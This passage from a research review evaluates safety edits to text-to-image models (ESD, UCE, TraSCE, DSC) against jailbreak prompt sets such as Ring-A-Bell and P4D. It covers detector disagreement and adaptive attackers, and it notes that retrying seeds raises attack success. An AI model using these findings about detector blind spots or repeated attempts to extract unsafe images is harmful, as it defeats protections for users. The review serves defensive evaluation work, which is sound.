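Editing methods designed for older models can also lose their effect on newer ones. On I2P, Schramowski and colleagues' set of prompts from real users, NudeNet flagged 605 images from the unprotected FLUX.1-dev, 506 after ESD, 173 after UCE and 10 with TraSCE. UCE also caused a large drop in CLIP score, from 30.87 to 24.56.

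The editing methods work even less well on models that need only a few steps. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) reports that Ring-A-Bell attacks on FLUX Schnell succeeded 84.7 per cent of the time without protection, 70.4 per cent after ESD and 70.2 per cent after UCE. The paper's own method, DICE, lowered the rate to 31.9 per cent. Such models usually run without guidance, so an operator cannot simply use a plain negative prompt instead.

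### What the detectors miss

A low attack success rate means that a detector found little nudity, but the images may contain nudity it missed. The clearest evidence comes from *Decoupled Safety Control*, in which four automatic detectors and human annotators judged the same MMA-Diffusion images. DSC is the paper's own method, and SGF is Safety-Guided Flow. Each figure is the percentage of images judged unsafe.

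| Judge | SLD with SGF | SLD with DSC | SAFREE with SGF | SAFREE with DSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 29.7 | 16.9 | 42.3 | 16.7 |
| Q16 | 31.2 | 18.1 | 43.7 | 17.4 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 43.1 | 12.8 | 51.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.2 | 12.1 | 48.7 | 6.9 |
| Human annotators | 44.1 | 15.3 | 47.9 | 13.1 |

DSC did better than SGF according to every judge, so the ranking is solid for these images, but the rates are unreliable. For SLD with SGF, NudeNet flagged 29.7 per cent of images while people considered 44.1 per cent unsafe, so it missed at least 32 per cent of the images people considered unsafe. In the DSC columns, it flagged slightly more than people did. The error depends on the safeguard, perhaps because each one leaves a different kind of borderline image, so no single correction factor would fix the rates.

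Detectors can disagree much more than this. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, NudeNet flagged 3.2 per cent of images from an edited version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, while a second detector, labelled SD-Checker, flagged 43.1 per cent. On an edited FLUX Schnell, the rates were 4.6 and 26.9 per cent. SD-Checker may raise more false alarms, or it may respond to sexual content without exposed body parts. The two explanations are hard to tell apart without human labels for the images.

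Using the same detector to build a safeguard and to evaluate it is also a problem, because the method can learn to avoid what that detector recognises and leave other nudity in place. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) used NudeNet to guide the retraining of several edited models, but evaluated them with a different detector in its main experiment. A separate test, labelled as a same-classifier diagnostic, used NudeNet for both purposes. In that test, the number of flagged images for one editing method fell from 227 to 18 out of 4,000. This drop shows how well the training reduced NudeNet's detections, but measuring how much nudity it removed requires the independent detector.

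### Attackers who adapt

All these prompt sets are fixed and predate most of the safeguards. A low attack success rate therefore shows that old attacks no longer work, but not how hard it would be to find new ones with the safeguard in place.

According to Jain and colleagues, the P4D prompts target models protected by ESD and SLD. In their test, nearly all the prompts succeeded on the unprotected model, but only 9.3 per cent succeeded against ESD. In Choi and colleagues' test, 15.2 per cent succeeded against ESD. The prompts seem to have lost much of their effect even on a method they were made to attack, perhaps because the edited model, the seed or the sampler had changed. If a fixed set of published prompts can fail for such incidental reasons, its failure against TraSCE or CRG is weak evidence that either can resist an attacker who prepares for it.

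Attackers can also try more than once. Jain and colleagues assume that an attacker may send any prompt with any seed, but a test with one image per prompt tries each prompt only once. If each attempt independently had a 2.1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.979²⁰, or about 35 per cent.

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* shows that the choice of seed can also change a ranking. With one fixed seed for 200 prompts, NudeNet flagged seven images from a model edited with Receler and nine from one edited with ESD. With 20 random seeds per prompt, it flagged 251 images for Receler and 212 for ESD. ESD's average failure rate rose only from 4.5 to 5.3 per cent, but 212 flagged images are enough for each of the 200 prompts to have produced at least one. The totals don't show how many prompts did, because the failures may have been concentrated on a few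 of them.

A stronger test would have independent testers search separately for prompts that defeat each safeguard, with the same number of attempts for each, and would report how often they succeeded. One of the safeguards tested would have to be a plain negative prompt. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that CRG may be vulnerable to adaptive prompts, and Jain and colleagues note that their account of guidance collapse could help someone design stronger attacks.
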